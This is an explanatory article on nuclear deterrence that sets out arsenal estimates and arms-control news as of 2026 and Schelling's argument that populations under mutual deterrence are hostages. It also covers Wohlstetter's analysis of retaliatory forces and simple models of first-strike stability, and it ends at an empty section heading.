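# Civilian populations as mutual hostages under nuclear deterrence

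## Nuclear deterrence, its weapons and its targets

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built their relations around it during the Cold War, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The threat is meant to influence a government, but carrying it out would mostly harm the people in its cities. In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling compared populations in that position to hostages.

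Deterrence is much older than nuclear weapons. A shop owner who wants to stop theft can lock her expensive goods in a glass case, so that a thief will probably leave with nothing. Or she can keep them on open shelves and prosecute everyone she catches. Strategists call the first approach "deterrence by denial", because the attempt looks likely to fail. They call the second "deterrence by punishment", because the attempt may well succeed but the thief will regret it.

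Let G be what an attacker stands to gain and q the chance that the attack secures it. Let C be the loss that the defender can inflict afterwards and p the chance that the defender does so. If the alternative is the status quo, valued at zero, attacking is worthwhile only when qG is greater than pC. Denial lowers q, while punishment raises C or p and leaves q unchanged.

Nuclear weapons enormously increased the cost a government can threaten to impose. They did not make it comparably more likely that the threat would be carried out, since a government may doubt that its adversary would launch an attack so destructive that doing so could be suicidal. Nuclear powers still rely mainly on the threat of punishment, because no country has found a reliable way to stop a large missile attack. "Deterrence" without any further label therefore usually means preventing an act by threatening a cost that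 outweighs its gain.

### Strikes and targets

A threat of punishment is vulnerable because the attacker may destroy the weapons that would carry it out. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. The term is narrower than "first use". If a country losing a conventional war fires one small nuclear weapon at a column of tanks, it has used nuclear weapons first but has not attempted a first strike.

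Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with great destruction after absorbing a first strike. It depends on how many weapons would survive that strike, which can be far fewer than the country owns. A hundred bombers parked on two airfields are less useful for this purpose than twenty missiles that the attacker cannot find. Strategists call a force survivable if enough of it would remain after a first strike to retaliate.

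Counterforce targeting means aiming at an adversary's weapons, above all its nuclear forces. Countervalue targeting means aiming at what an adversary values, chiefly cities, people and industry. Counterforce targeting requires more accuracy and speed, because a buried missile silo may survive a near miss, and hitting it is useful only while the missile is still inside. A city is large, easily damaged and fixed in place, so a warhead that lands a kilometre off still wrecks much of it, and a day's delay changes little.

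Counterforce targeting requires many accurate warheads, good intelligence and speed, while countervalue targeting needs fairly few warheads, of almost any quality, as long as they survive. A first strike is inherently a counterforce attack, but a country that has lost most of its weapons can still threaten cities with the rest. In the 1960s, American planners turned this remaining threat into a numerical standard called assured destruction.

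Some weapons are plainly meant for military targets. The United States completed the first unit of a new bomb, the B61-13, in 2025. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes its official purpose as use against "certain harder and large-area military targets". In practice, military targets are harder to separate from civilians. Ports, airfields, command centres and arms factories often stand in or beside cities, and an attack on them would kill many of the people nearby, however planners classified the target.

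### How easily an attacker could find each weapon

States can deliver long-range nuclear weapons with bombers or with missiles launched from silos, vehicles or submarines. The value of each for a second strike depends mostly on how easily an attacker could find and destroy it before its owner used it.

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground with a missile inside. Satellites can photograph it during construction, and it never moves, so an attacker knows where to aim years in advance. Only the strength of its structure protects it, and an attacker would probably assign it two accurate warheads to be fairly sure of destroying it. The owner can also launch the missile before those warheads arrive, but would have to decide within minutes, based on evidence from radars and satellites.

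China and the United States nonetheless continue to rely on silos. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, according to Kristensen and Korda. The American Minuteman III, a silo missile due to retire in the mid-2030s, will now serve until at least 2050 because its replacement is years late.

Mobile missiles are carried and launched from heavy vehicles. In garrison, these launchers are less protected than silos and about as easy to locate. Once a launcher has driven into a forest, the attacker has to find it, and may have to find it again if it moves while the attacking missile is in the air. Russia deploys its Yars missile both in silos and on mobile launchers. China also has mobile units and may now be putting warheads on a few of them during peacetime exercises.

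A submarine on patrol is the hardest nuclear launcher to find. Radar does not penetrate seawater, nuclear propulsion lets the vessel stay submerged for months, and it can hide in a large area of ocean. A submarine in port is a large target at a known location, so a navy's second-strike capability depends on the boats it has at sea. Britain currently keeps its entire nuclear arsenal on submarines. The United States, Russia and China are replacing or adding to their nuclear-armed submarines, though the first of the new American Columbia class is running about 17 months late.

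Bombers on the ground are vulnerable because they stand on a small number of known airfields, and one warhead could wreck a whole base. With enough warning, though, they can take off, and their crews can turn back if the alarm proves false, which no missile can do after launch. Bombers that continue need hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences.

Russia and China have all four types, while the United States has no mobile land-based missiles. Spreading warheads over several types makes it harder to destroy them all, since an attacker who learned to track submarines would still have to deal with the silos.

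### Who has nuclear weapons, and how many

Nine countries together had roughly 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026. That figure and those in the table come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally for the Federation of American Scientists that has since been updated to 2026. SIPRI's total is identical, but it doesn't independently confirm the figure because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both counts.

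| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads awaiting dismantlement |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

These figures are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others. The American figure builds on the government's declassified count of 3,748 warheads in September 2023. The Israeli estimate is 90 warheads. Israel's plutonium production would have been enough for 100 to 200, but the figure also reflects its delivery systems and American intelligence estimates. North Korea may have had enough material for 90 or more warheads and may have assembled about 60.

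Most of the world's warheads could not be launched at short notice. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft in January 2026, and that between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China stores the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, with perhaps 34 deployed. Pakistan and India also store theirs separately, except perhaps for a few Indian ones. Separate storage makes an unauthorised or hasty launch harder, but it also gives an attacker a chance to strike before the warheads are on their missiles.

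The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and has fallen since, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The stockpiles available for use grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, although part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of Russian forces. China's grew from about 600 to 620, and in 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

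### What remains of the limits on American and Russian forces

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than half a century.

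Kristensen and colleagues put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at 1,796 and those of the United States at 1,670. Both totals exceed the old treaty ceiling because they include weapons kept at bomber bases, which the treaty's own figures left out, so the excess is not a sign of cheating.

Verification ended well before the treaty expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, which also ended the exchange of data. Each government has to judge the other's numbers from its own intelligence, which Höller (2026) calls a fragile basis in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*.

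Russia's conditional promise to observe the old limits remains, but Moscow can withdraw it at any time. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year if Washington did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China was building without constraint and Russia's shorter-range weapons were not counted, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

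Either country could deploy more warheads without building new missiles, because many existing missiles carry fewer than they could. Russia would mainly load more warheads onto each modernised missile, while the United States could draw on its reserve of about 1,930 warheads and put empty launchers back into service, as The Washington Times (2026) described in June. A month later Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, claimed that Washington had confirmed it was ready to do this and to convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role, though it had announced no direct increase. This is Russia's account of US intentions, reported on a Russian state news site (Mamrov, 2026).

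Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no reason to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, but that the leaders' contacts might bring detailed discussion nearer, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported.

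Some Cold War arrangements survive. The United States and Russia still have an agreement to warn each other before certain missile launches, and both run risk reduction centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) recalls that the Americans used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that their alert was not directed at Russia. Such channels make it less likely that one side mistakes a test or an alert for an attack, but they do not limit either side's weapons.

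### One warhead on a city

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the United States Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated the casualties if a single one-megaton warhead struck Detroit at night and without warning. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, more than sixty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In a metropolitan area of about 4.3 million people, an explosion in the air above the city would kill about 470,000 and injure some 630,000. The blast from a ground-level explosion would kill fewer, about 220,000, but the explosion would also throw up radioactive fallout. For Leningrad, which had a similar population but was more densely built, the report estimated about 890,000 deaths from an air burst.

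These numbers are rough and based on blast. The agency estimated burns separately because they depend on the weather and on how many people are outdoors. Most warheads on today's missiles are also smaller than a megaton. That lowers the toll, but not in proportion to yield, because the area that blast destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of the yield. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys about a fifth of the area that a one-megaton warhead does, and ten of them aimed at separate points destroy about twice as much as the one-megaton warhead. A British submarine carries about 40 warheads.

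## Schelling's argument that threatened populations are hostages

A Soviet warhead that destroyed Detroit would have done almost nothing to stop the United States from launching its missiles. The Soviet Union could gain only from the threat of destroying the city, which might influence the American government's decisions. Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining, built his account of nuclear weapons on that fact. He treated a nuclear standoff as a bargain between enemies who also share an interest in not being destroyed.

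### Taking something and making someone give it

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished two uses of armed force, brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds what its user wants, and it works if the user is stronger than whoever stands in the way. The power to hurt works by influencing an opponent's decision. For example, a navy that can't capture a harbour may still get it by shelling the owner's other ports until he would rather hand it over.

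Opposing strengths cancel out because two armies cannot both overpower each other, but two countries can both hurt each other terribly, and the suffering of one does not relieve the other. Brute force has to be used to succeed, while the best threat is one that nobody has to carry out. Coercion also needs a victim who can suffer and choose. The threat of a collision may make a driver brake, but it has no effect on a vehicle with nobody in it.

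Attacks that cause much the same suffering can be either brute force or coercion, depending on their purpose. Schelling's example was the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting the Comanches down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors behave differently was coercion.

According to Schelling, Genghis Khan's Mongols at first killed the people they defeated, who could then never become dangerous again. Later Genghis Khan found captives more useful alive, and drove them ahead of his army, including women, children and old men, so that anyone who resisted would probably kill them first.

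Schelling concluded that hostages show the power to hurt "in its purest form". Killing a soldier mixes the two kinds of force, because it hurts his family but also weakens his army. Killing a hostage normally leaves the enemy as strong as before. The captor gains only if fear for the hostage changes what somebody else does, and he loses that influence once the hostage is dead. The Mongol example fits slightly less well, because a line of captives also shields the soldiers behind it.

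### Hurting people without first winning the war

For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's troops before it could do much harm to the civilians behind them. Schelling pointed out that in the First World War, German soldiers could not have killed millions of French civilians without first breaking through the Allied lines. Once an army had won, fear of what it might do helped settle the terms of surrender.

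There were some exceptions. Naval blockades hurt whole countries, and General Sherman deliberately tried to make the American Civil War unbearable for Southerners when he marched through Georgia. Germany could hit Britain with V-2 rockets without first defeating the Allied armies, but the rockets carried too little explosive to be decisive.

With nuclear weapons, a government no longer has to win a war before it can destroy an enemy's cities. It can destroy them before any battle or while it is losing. Winning no longer protects a country's own cities, because the loser may still be able to destroy them.

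Schelling thought nuclear weapons changed how quickly a population could be killed, not how many people could die. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he believed the United States could have exterminated its population with ordinary bombing, blockade, invasion and deliberately spread disease. That would have taken a long time, and he doubted that Americans would have continued once the fury of the war had passed. A nuclear war could kill on that scale within hours, before anyone had calmed down or reconsidered.

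Distance matters as much as speed. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from Gallic tribes he distrusted, so that he could punish a revolt without marching into their territory. Hippias, a tyrant of Athens, was safe on the walled Acropolis with plenty of food until his besiegers caught the children of his family and followers on their way out of the country. He then agreed to leave within five days. Schelling added in a footnote that someone who can kill children from far away does not need to catch them first.

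### The argument of 1960

Schelling had already applied this idea to whole nations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He started from the problem that two enemies may both prefer peace and still fail to agree on it, because each expects the other to cheat. Companies deal with this by signing contracts. Schelling observed that being open to a lawsuit helps a company, since few people would lend money to a borrower they could not sue. But the United States and the Soviet Union had no court that could punish a surprise attack.

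Like a court, a hostage can help enforce an agreement. If a king sends his son to live with a rival, the rival can punish the king for breaking his word, even if neither likes or trusts the other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (*Daedalus*, autumn 1960; reprinted 2005), Schelling recalled that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass to show that the wine was not poisoned. He thought it might even help if both sides admitted that they distrusted each other completely, since pretending otherwise made it harder to see the interests they shared.

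Schelling described a modern version of giving hostages. Every American five-year-old would spend a year at a kindergarten in the Soviet Union, and each new class would arrive before the old one left. He saw no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia. He was less sure that the Russians would be confident of this, because nobody can directly observe what a foreign government values. For example, a king who offered his daughter as a hostage might be unable to convince his enemy that he was fond of her.

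Nuclear weapons made it unnecessary to send children abroad as hostages, because each government could already kill the other's children where they lived. Schelling argued that a country that leaves its population undefended makes its people hostages, just as if it had physically handed them to the enemy.

Schelling concluded that the balance of terror, as people then called the nuclear standoff, amounted to a "tacit understanding backed by a total exchange of all conceivable hostages". Each side refrains from attacking, with the people of both countries as security, and no signed agreement is needed. In the *Daedalus* essay he pointed to a pause in nuclear testing that both powers seemed to be observing without a written agreement, presumably because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

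The conclusion holds only if the balance is stable, which for Schelling meant that neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He also wrote that Americans might not want to exchange "quite that many hostages" for this particular understanding with this particular enemy. He defended the arrangement on the ground that enemies with no court to turn to might have no other way to strike a bargain. The essay described the standoff as equivalent to an exchange of hostages only "in some ways". Schelling claimed that stabilised deterrence was better than war, but the essay called it "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world.

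### Four conditions

Schelling's remarks on coercion imply four conditions for holding someone hostage. The holder must be able to harm the hostages, the other side must care about them, and the harm must depend on what the other side does. Complying must also bring safety, because the prospect of certain death, as Schelling put it, gives a person "no choice".

The simple test for deterrence, which weighs an attacker's likely gain, qG, against its likely punishment, pC, assumes that a government which holds back loses nothing. Suppose instead that its people have a chance s of suffering the same loss C even if it behaves. Attacking is then worthwhile when

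qG > (p − s)C.

A holder that is able and willing to do the harm keeps p high, and a government that cares about the victims has a large C. The harm depends on the government's conduct if p is greater than s, and compliance is safe if s is close to zero. With p at 0.9 and s at 0.1, the threat gives the government an incentive of 0.8C to comply. If s rises to 0.6, the government still does better by complying, but the incentive falls to 0.3C. If s reaches 0.9, the threat gives it no incentive to comply, however many people would die.

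An ordinary kidnapping meets the first three conditions. The kidnapper can kill the captive, the family cares whether he does, and his decision depends on the ransom. Safety is harder to guarantee, because a freed captive can go to the police. Schelling noticed that the kidnapper and the captive may both desperately want a binding promise of silence and find no way to make one. One solution was for the captive to confess to something shameful, or commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each had a hold over the other. Without such a device, the family may pay and still lose the captive, and if they expect that, they have less reason to pay.

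A siege is harder to classify. At Vera Cruz in 1847, after American guns had shelled the city for two days, foreign consuls asked General Winfield Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. He refused. According to *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he was counting on pressure from inside the city to make it surrender, and he warned that his men would fire on anyone who tried to leave. The civilians were hostages in the full sense if the Mexican commander cared about them and could expect Scott to stop the attack once the city surrendered.

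Those two expectations can fail. At Alesia in 52 BC, the besieged Gauls sent out the people too old or ill to fight, who begged the Romans to take them as slaves. Caesar posted guards to keep them out. The people sent out were poor hostages because the defenders had already decided to risk losing them, although they would have used up the town's food if they had stayed. Hunger puts pressure on a commander and also weakens his soldiers, so a siege combines coercion with brute force.

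A besieging general also needs control of his own army, because surrendering saves nobody if the soldiers would sack the town anyway. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king urges the town of Harfleur to surrender while his soldiers still obey him. His warning gives the town a good reason to hurry, but it also casts doubt on his promise of safety.

Someone who means to kill the victims whatever happens is not holding hostages. He may have complete power over them, and their relatives may be desperate, but s equals p, so the threat gives no reason to comply. Early Mongol practice was like this. If the people inside a city know that the army outside will kill everyone, they may as well fight, since they might at least delay it. A government that wants to deter an enemy must therefore not only threaten the enemy's people but also convince the enemy that restraint will keep them alive.

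### Where the comparison strains

When a ruler sent his son to a rival's court as a hostage, the rival learned something about the ruler's intentions. No government sent the people of Detroit or Leningrad to its rival, but Schelling treated a decision to go without defences as a way of handing the population over. That works only for a government that could have defended its people. If no defence is possible, their exposure is no evidence of peaceful intent. It still gives the government a reason for restraint, so the argument for deterrence holds, but the exchange of hostages looks much less like a deliberate bargain.

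The besieged city is probably the closer precedent, since its people stay at home and cannot escape. Under nuclear deterrence, each country in effect besieges the other. The civilians never agreed to this arrangement, which matters for the moral case against it.

These hostages cannot be released either. A kidnapper can free a captive, and a king can return a prince when a treaty ends. A government could dismantle its missiles, but it would still know how to build more, and its adversary would have to rely on inspections to be sure that none remained. Compliance averts an attack for now but leaves the threat in place, so it gives a population much less safety than a ransom gives a freed captive.

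A traditional captor could kill one hostage and wait for an answer, but a large nuclear attack could kill most of the hostages before the governments had exchanged a message, ending any further hold over the other side. Schelling argued that threats are often more believable in small instalments, because carrying out each one harms the threatener less and the first few serve as lessons. Nuclear weapons could in principle be used this gradually. Schelling imagined a war in which bombs could fall only one a day, and thought it would resemble an enormous campaign of terrorism. Strategists separately debated whether governments could spare cities after a nuclear war had begun.

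Holding a foreign city hostage is also less secure than holding a prisoner, because a successful first strike would free the attacker's people from danger while leaving the victim's people exposed. Schelling compared this to two gunfighters who can each kill the other, though only the slower one dies. For both populations to remain hostages, both sides therefore need second-strike capability.

Once deterrence has failed, killing the hostages gains nothing, so it's unclear why anyone would carry out the threat. Schelling himself pointed out that a hundred million Soviet deaths would have been useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they came afterwards. A kidnapper might kill a captive so that the next family pays, but a country that has just been destroyed has little reason to protect its reputation. Schelling's general answer was that the threatener should bind itself in advance,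 perhaps by leaving the decision to someone with a stronger motive or by making the response automatic. Automatic retaliation is more believable, but it could also follow a false alarm, and he left the choice between automatic response and deliberate control unresolved. An attacker doesn't have to be sure of retaliation to be deterred, though. If C is the loss of a whole society, even a modest probability of retaliation, p, may be enough.

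### Weapons that can hurt only people

Treating populations as hostages reverses some ordinary judgements about weapons. Schelling argued in 1960 that a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's nuclear forces, is "profoundly defensive". Its owner has no reason to fire first, because doing so would leave the enemy's missiles intact and bring retaliation. But an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, and gives the enemy a reason to strike before that.

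Bernard Brodie, another American strategist, had suggested that deterrence might even call for "super-dirty" bombs, designed to spread a lot of radioactive fallout, because only a few weapons might survive a first strike and the enemy would have to fear even those. Schelling noted that fallout acts fairly slowly, so it is of little use to an attacker who has to destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched, but it makes retaliation worse.

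"Defensive" is a strange word for a weapon that protects nobody once a war has started. Schelling meant only that it gives no incentive for a surprise attack on another nuclear power, and he said in a footnote that he was leaving other dangers aside. Against a country that cannot retaliate, a weapon that destroys cities is very effective for extortion, as his later account of Hiroshima shows. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* he wrote that the bomb's political target was "the survivors in Tokyo", whom the Americans wanted to surrender.

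Whether a weapon can hurt only people also depends partly on how well the enemy protects its own weapons. An inaccurate missile might be useful only for retaliation against a country that relies on silos, but suitable for a first strike against one that relies on unprotected bombers. The second country could change that by sheltering its aircraft.

Schelling expected most weapons to fall between the two extremes. They could survive an attack and retaliate against cities, but they would also do some damage to the other side's forces if fired first. Banning every such weapon might leave too few for retaliation. He thought negotiators should begin instead with weapons so exposed that their owner would have to fire them first or lose them.

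## What makes a balance between two retaliatory forces stable

Two countries can have the same number of nuclear weapons and still be in great danger from each other. For Schelling, a balance was stable only if each country could still retaliate after the other struck first.

Thomas Schelling compared nuclear powers to gunfighters who were equally matched but each had a reason to shoot first. The survivor could honestly say that he had killed in self-defence. If both men were sure to live long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would gain anything by drawing first, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other was about to draw.

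Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. He also thought defending bombers was more useful than defending cities. An air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago would be discouraging, but one that reliably saved a large part of the bomber force might deter the attack.

The same reasoning led him to want the enemy's weapons to be safe too. If Soviet leaders feared losing their missiles to an American surprise attack, they would have a reason to strike early. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, partly to learn how to hide its own, but he suggested that Americans should perhaps hope the search would fail.

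### Why a few surviving bombs may not be enough

In the late 1950s, many commentators thought a major war became almost impossible as soon as both sides had nuclear weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that this was badly wrong. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military problems.

Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, it would still be insane for the Russians to attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach Russia. Even if the Americans kept the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving so large an attack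 at about one in a million.

Surviving is only part of the problem. Wohlstetter listed six things that a retaliatory force must do:

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime
- survive the enemy's attack
- get a decision to retaliate, and receive the order
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles
- destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated his cities

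A force that fails at any of these doesn't retaliate. A bomber with an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the five wartime stages would have only about a 33 per cent chance of surviving all five.

Solving one problem could make another worse. Submarines were hard to find but also hard to reach by radio. Spreading bombers over more bases helped them survive, but Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron cost about $500 million over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that missed or failed, the defender would spend roughly ten times as much as the attacker.

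He was therefore unimpressed by the American plan to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, an apparent answer to Soviet rockets after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. The missiles would be so close to the Soviet Union that it could attack them with much less warning and far more explosive power than it could send across an ocean. They might add a lot to America's ability to strike first but very little to its ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack.

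Wohlstetter also argued that a sane government might risk a nuclear war. More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and the country had recovered. If its leaders expected to lose a smaller war, or feared that a revolt in eastern Europe would spread to Russia, they might decide that a surprise attack was the smaller risk.

Wohlstetter probably overestimated Soviet strength at the time. Schelling later suspected that in 1959 the Soviet Union had no missiles that could reach Washington. But Wohlstetter's method didn't depend on that estimate. Judging whether a force can deter an attack still requires working out how much of the force would survive.

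### The missile duel

Schelling did a simple version of that calculation in 1960. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker has to destroy half of them, which takes about 200 missiles. If it has 400, the attacker has to destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each.

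| Defending missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Attacking missiles needed | Attackers for each defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

The general formula is easy to derive. Let N be the number of defending missiles, M the number that must survive, and p, in this calculation, the chance that one attacking missile destroys its target. An attacker who spreads A missiles evenly fires A/N at each target. Each target then survives with probability (1 − p) raised to the power A/N, which leaves N(1 − p)^(A/N) missiles on average. Setting that equal to M gives

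A = N ln(N/M) / −ln(1 − p).

Larger forces can make the balance more stable. If each missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, then each time the defender doubles its force, the attacker has twice as many targets and needs one more shot at each to leave the same number of survivors. Two countries with 200 missiles each are close to the danger point, because either could reduce the other to 100 by firing everything. If both have 800, an attacker who fires everything still leaves about 400.

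Larger forces make it harder to cheat on an arms treaty. If the limit is 200 missiles, a few hidden ones may be enough for a successful first strike. If the limit is 800, a country would have to build and hide about 1,600 more. For the same reason, a country with a larger force has less to fear from falling slightly behind.

This result depends heavily on the assumption, which Schelling put in a footnote, that the attacker can't see which missiles it has already destroyed. If it could check after every shot, it wouldn't waste any on missiles it had already destroyed, and would need only (N − M)/p missiles, or 600 against a force of 400 and 1,400 against a force of 800. However large the defending force grew, the attacker would never need more than two missiles for each one it faced. But checking takes time, which the defender could use to launch.

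In the formula, each attacking missile also carries only one warhead. If each carried three, and every warhead had an even chance of destroying its target, 267 missiles could destroy as many targets as 800 single-warhead missiles. A country with 400 of them could then disarm an equal opponent and still have 133 left. Guidance has improved enormously since 1960, and better accuracy has a similar effect. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, destroying three-quarters of a force of 400 takes 400 warheads rather than 800.

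Finally, the calculation treats each defending missile's survival as independent of the others'. That makes sense for silos spread across a prairie, but all of them may fail together if the attacker destroys the command centre that would order them to launch. Doubling the number of missiles does not remove that risk. Schelling thought the duel "much too specialized" to justify an arms race. He used it to show that reducing the number of weapons does not always make war less likely.

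### The fear of being struck first

Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would happily leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot. Governments can have the same fear. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, made watching for Western preparations for a nuclear strike its main objective, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2018).

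Strategists use the term crisis stability for the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack. A small model shows what that requires. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let F be what a country expects to lose if it strikes first and S what it expects to lose if the enemy does. If nobody attacks, it loses nothing. When it believes there is a chance r of being attacked, waiting has an expected cost of rS, so striking first costs less if

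r > F/S.

Suppose a country would suffer damage S of 100 if the enemy struck first, and damage F from retaliation if it struck first itself. If its first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, F might be 20, and striking first would reduce its expected damage once it thought an attack was more than 20 per cent likely. A crisis and a faulty radar might be enough to raise its estimate that high. If most of the enemy's missiles would survive, F might be 95, and a government that was 90 per cent sure of being attacked would still do slightly better to wait.

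So each government's willingness to wait depends mainly on how well its enemy's weapons would survive an attack. Among other simplifications, the model includes only two choices, attacking or waiting, although a real government could also telephone the other side or send its bombers into the air. It also leaves out any reluctance to kill millions of people because of a guess.

It also doesn't explain where r comes from. If each side knows the other is afraid, r might seem bound to rise until one side attacks. Schelling tested this with a game in which peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attacks 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also had some chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness, and both knew that chance.

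In this game the two sides' fears did not reinforce each other, though he had expected them to. If the chance of an irrational attack was 20 per cent on each side, both still preferred to wait, and knowing about the other's worries didn't change that. If it was 80 per cent on one side, the other would attack in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, would attack deliberately as well. With these payoffs, fear added nothing to the original danger when the chance was below 50 per cent, but made war certain when it was above.

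The danger of war can spiral gradually if people act from nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. A system that rarely misses a bomber will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. If one country feels less safe and orders its operators to react to weaker evidence, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its enemy a reason to react to weaker evidence too. Both end up in more danger than if they had left their systems alone. In the fully symmetrical version of this model, two countries that could enforce an agreement would do best to agree to have no warning systems. Few governments would accept that, and the conclusion no longer holds if one side is much more likely to attack deliberately.

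A country can gain from being less able to launch a surprise attack on its enemy. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, or they can't do business. In the same way, a government might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's protection against surprise attack.

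Even then, a lot depends on what each side expects the other to do. Economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes a game in which two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, he gets 40 and the other gets nothing. A player who expects friendliness does best to be friendly, but aggression is better once he thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be aggressive. Myerson was writing about personal relationships, but the incentives resemble those of two frightened nuclear powers that would both prefer peace but cannot safely achieve it alone.

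### Why would anyone retaliate?

The model assumes that the victim of a first strike would retaliate, although it would gain nothing by doing so. If an attacker feared only retaliation and thought there was a 50 percent chance of it, an F of 95 would fall to about 48. The balance would then be much less stable, even if the victim's weapons survived the strike.

Schelling returned to this problem in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He thought some threats hardly need stating, since nobody doubted that Americans would fight for California. But many people, including some in France, doubted that they would fight a nuclear war for France. President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

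A country can make a doubtful threat believable by removing its alternatives to carrying it out. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat, and an enemy who expects that will keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to assume that it will fight. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek did much the same when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the Communist mainland. They could hardly leave under fire, so an attack on the island would probably have forced them to fight and the United States to help them.

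In these cases the other side has the last chance to avoid a disaster. Retaliation after a nuclear attack is harder to commit to in advance, because a leader who is still alive can nearly always change his mind. Some leaders have tried to suggest otherwise. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". In October 1962 President Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone fired a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere.

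Schelling thought that carrying out Kennedy's threat would probably have been irrational, and the threat contradicted the administration's own policy of proportionate responses. But he didn't dismiss it, because announcing it must have made a full-scale response somewhat more likely, and nobody could be sure that a government under such pressure would act moderately.

### Threats that leave something to chance

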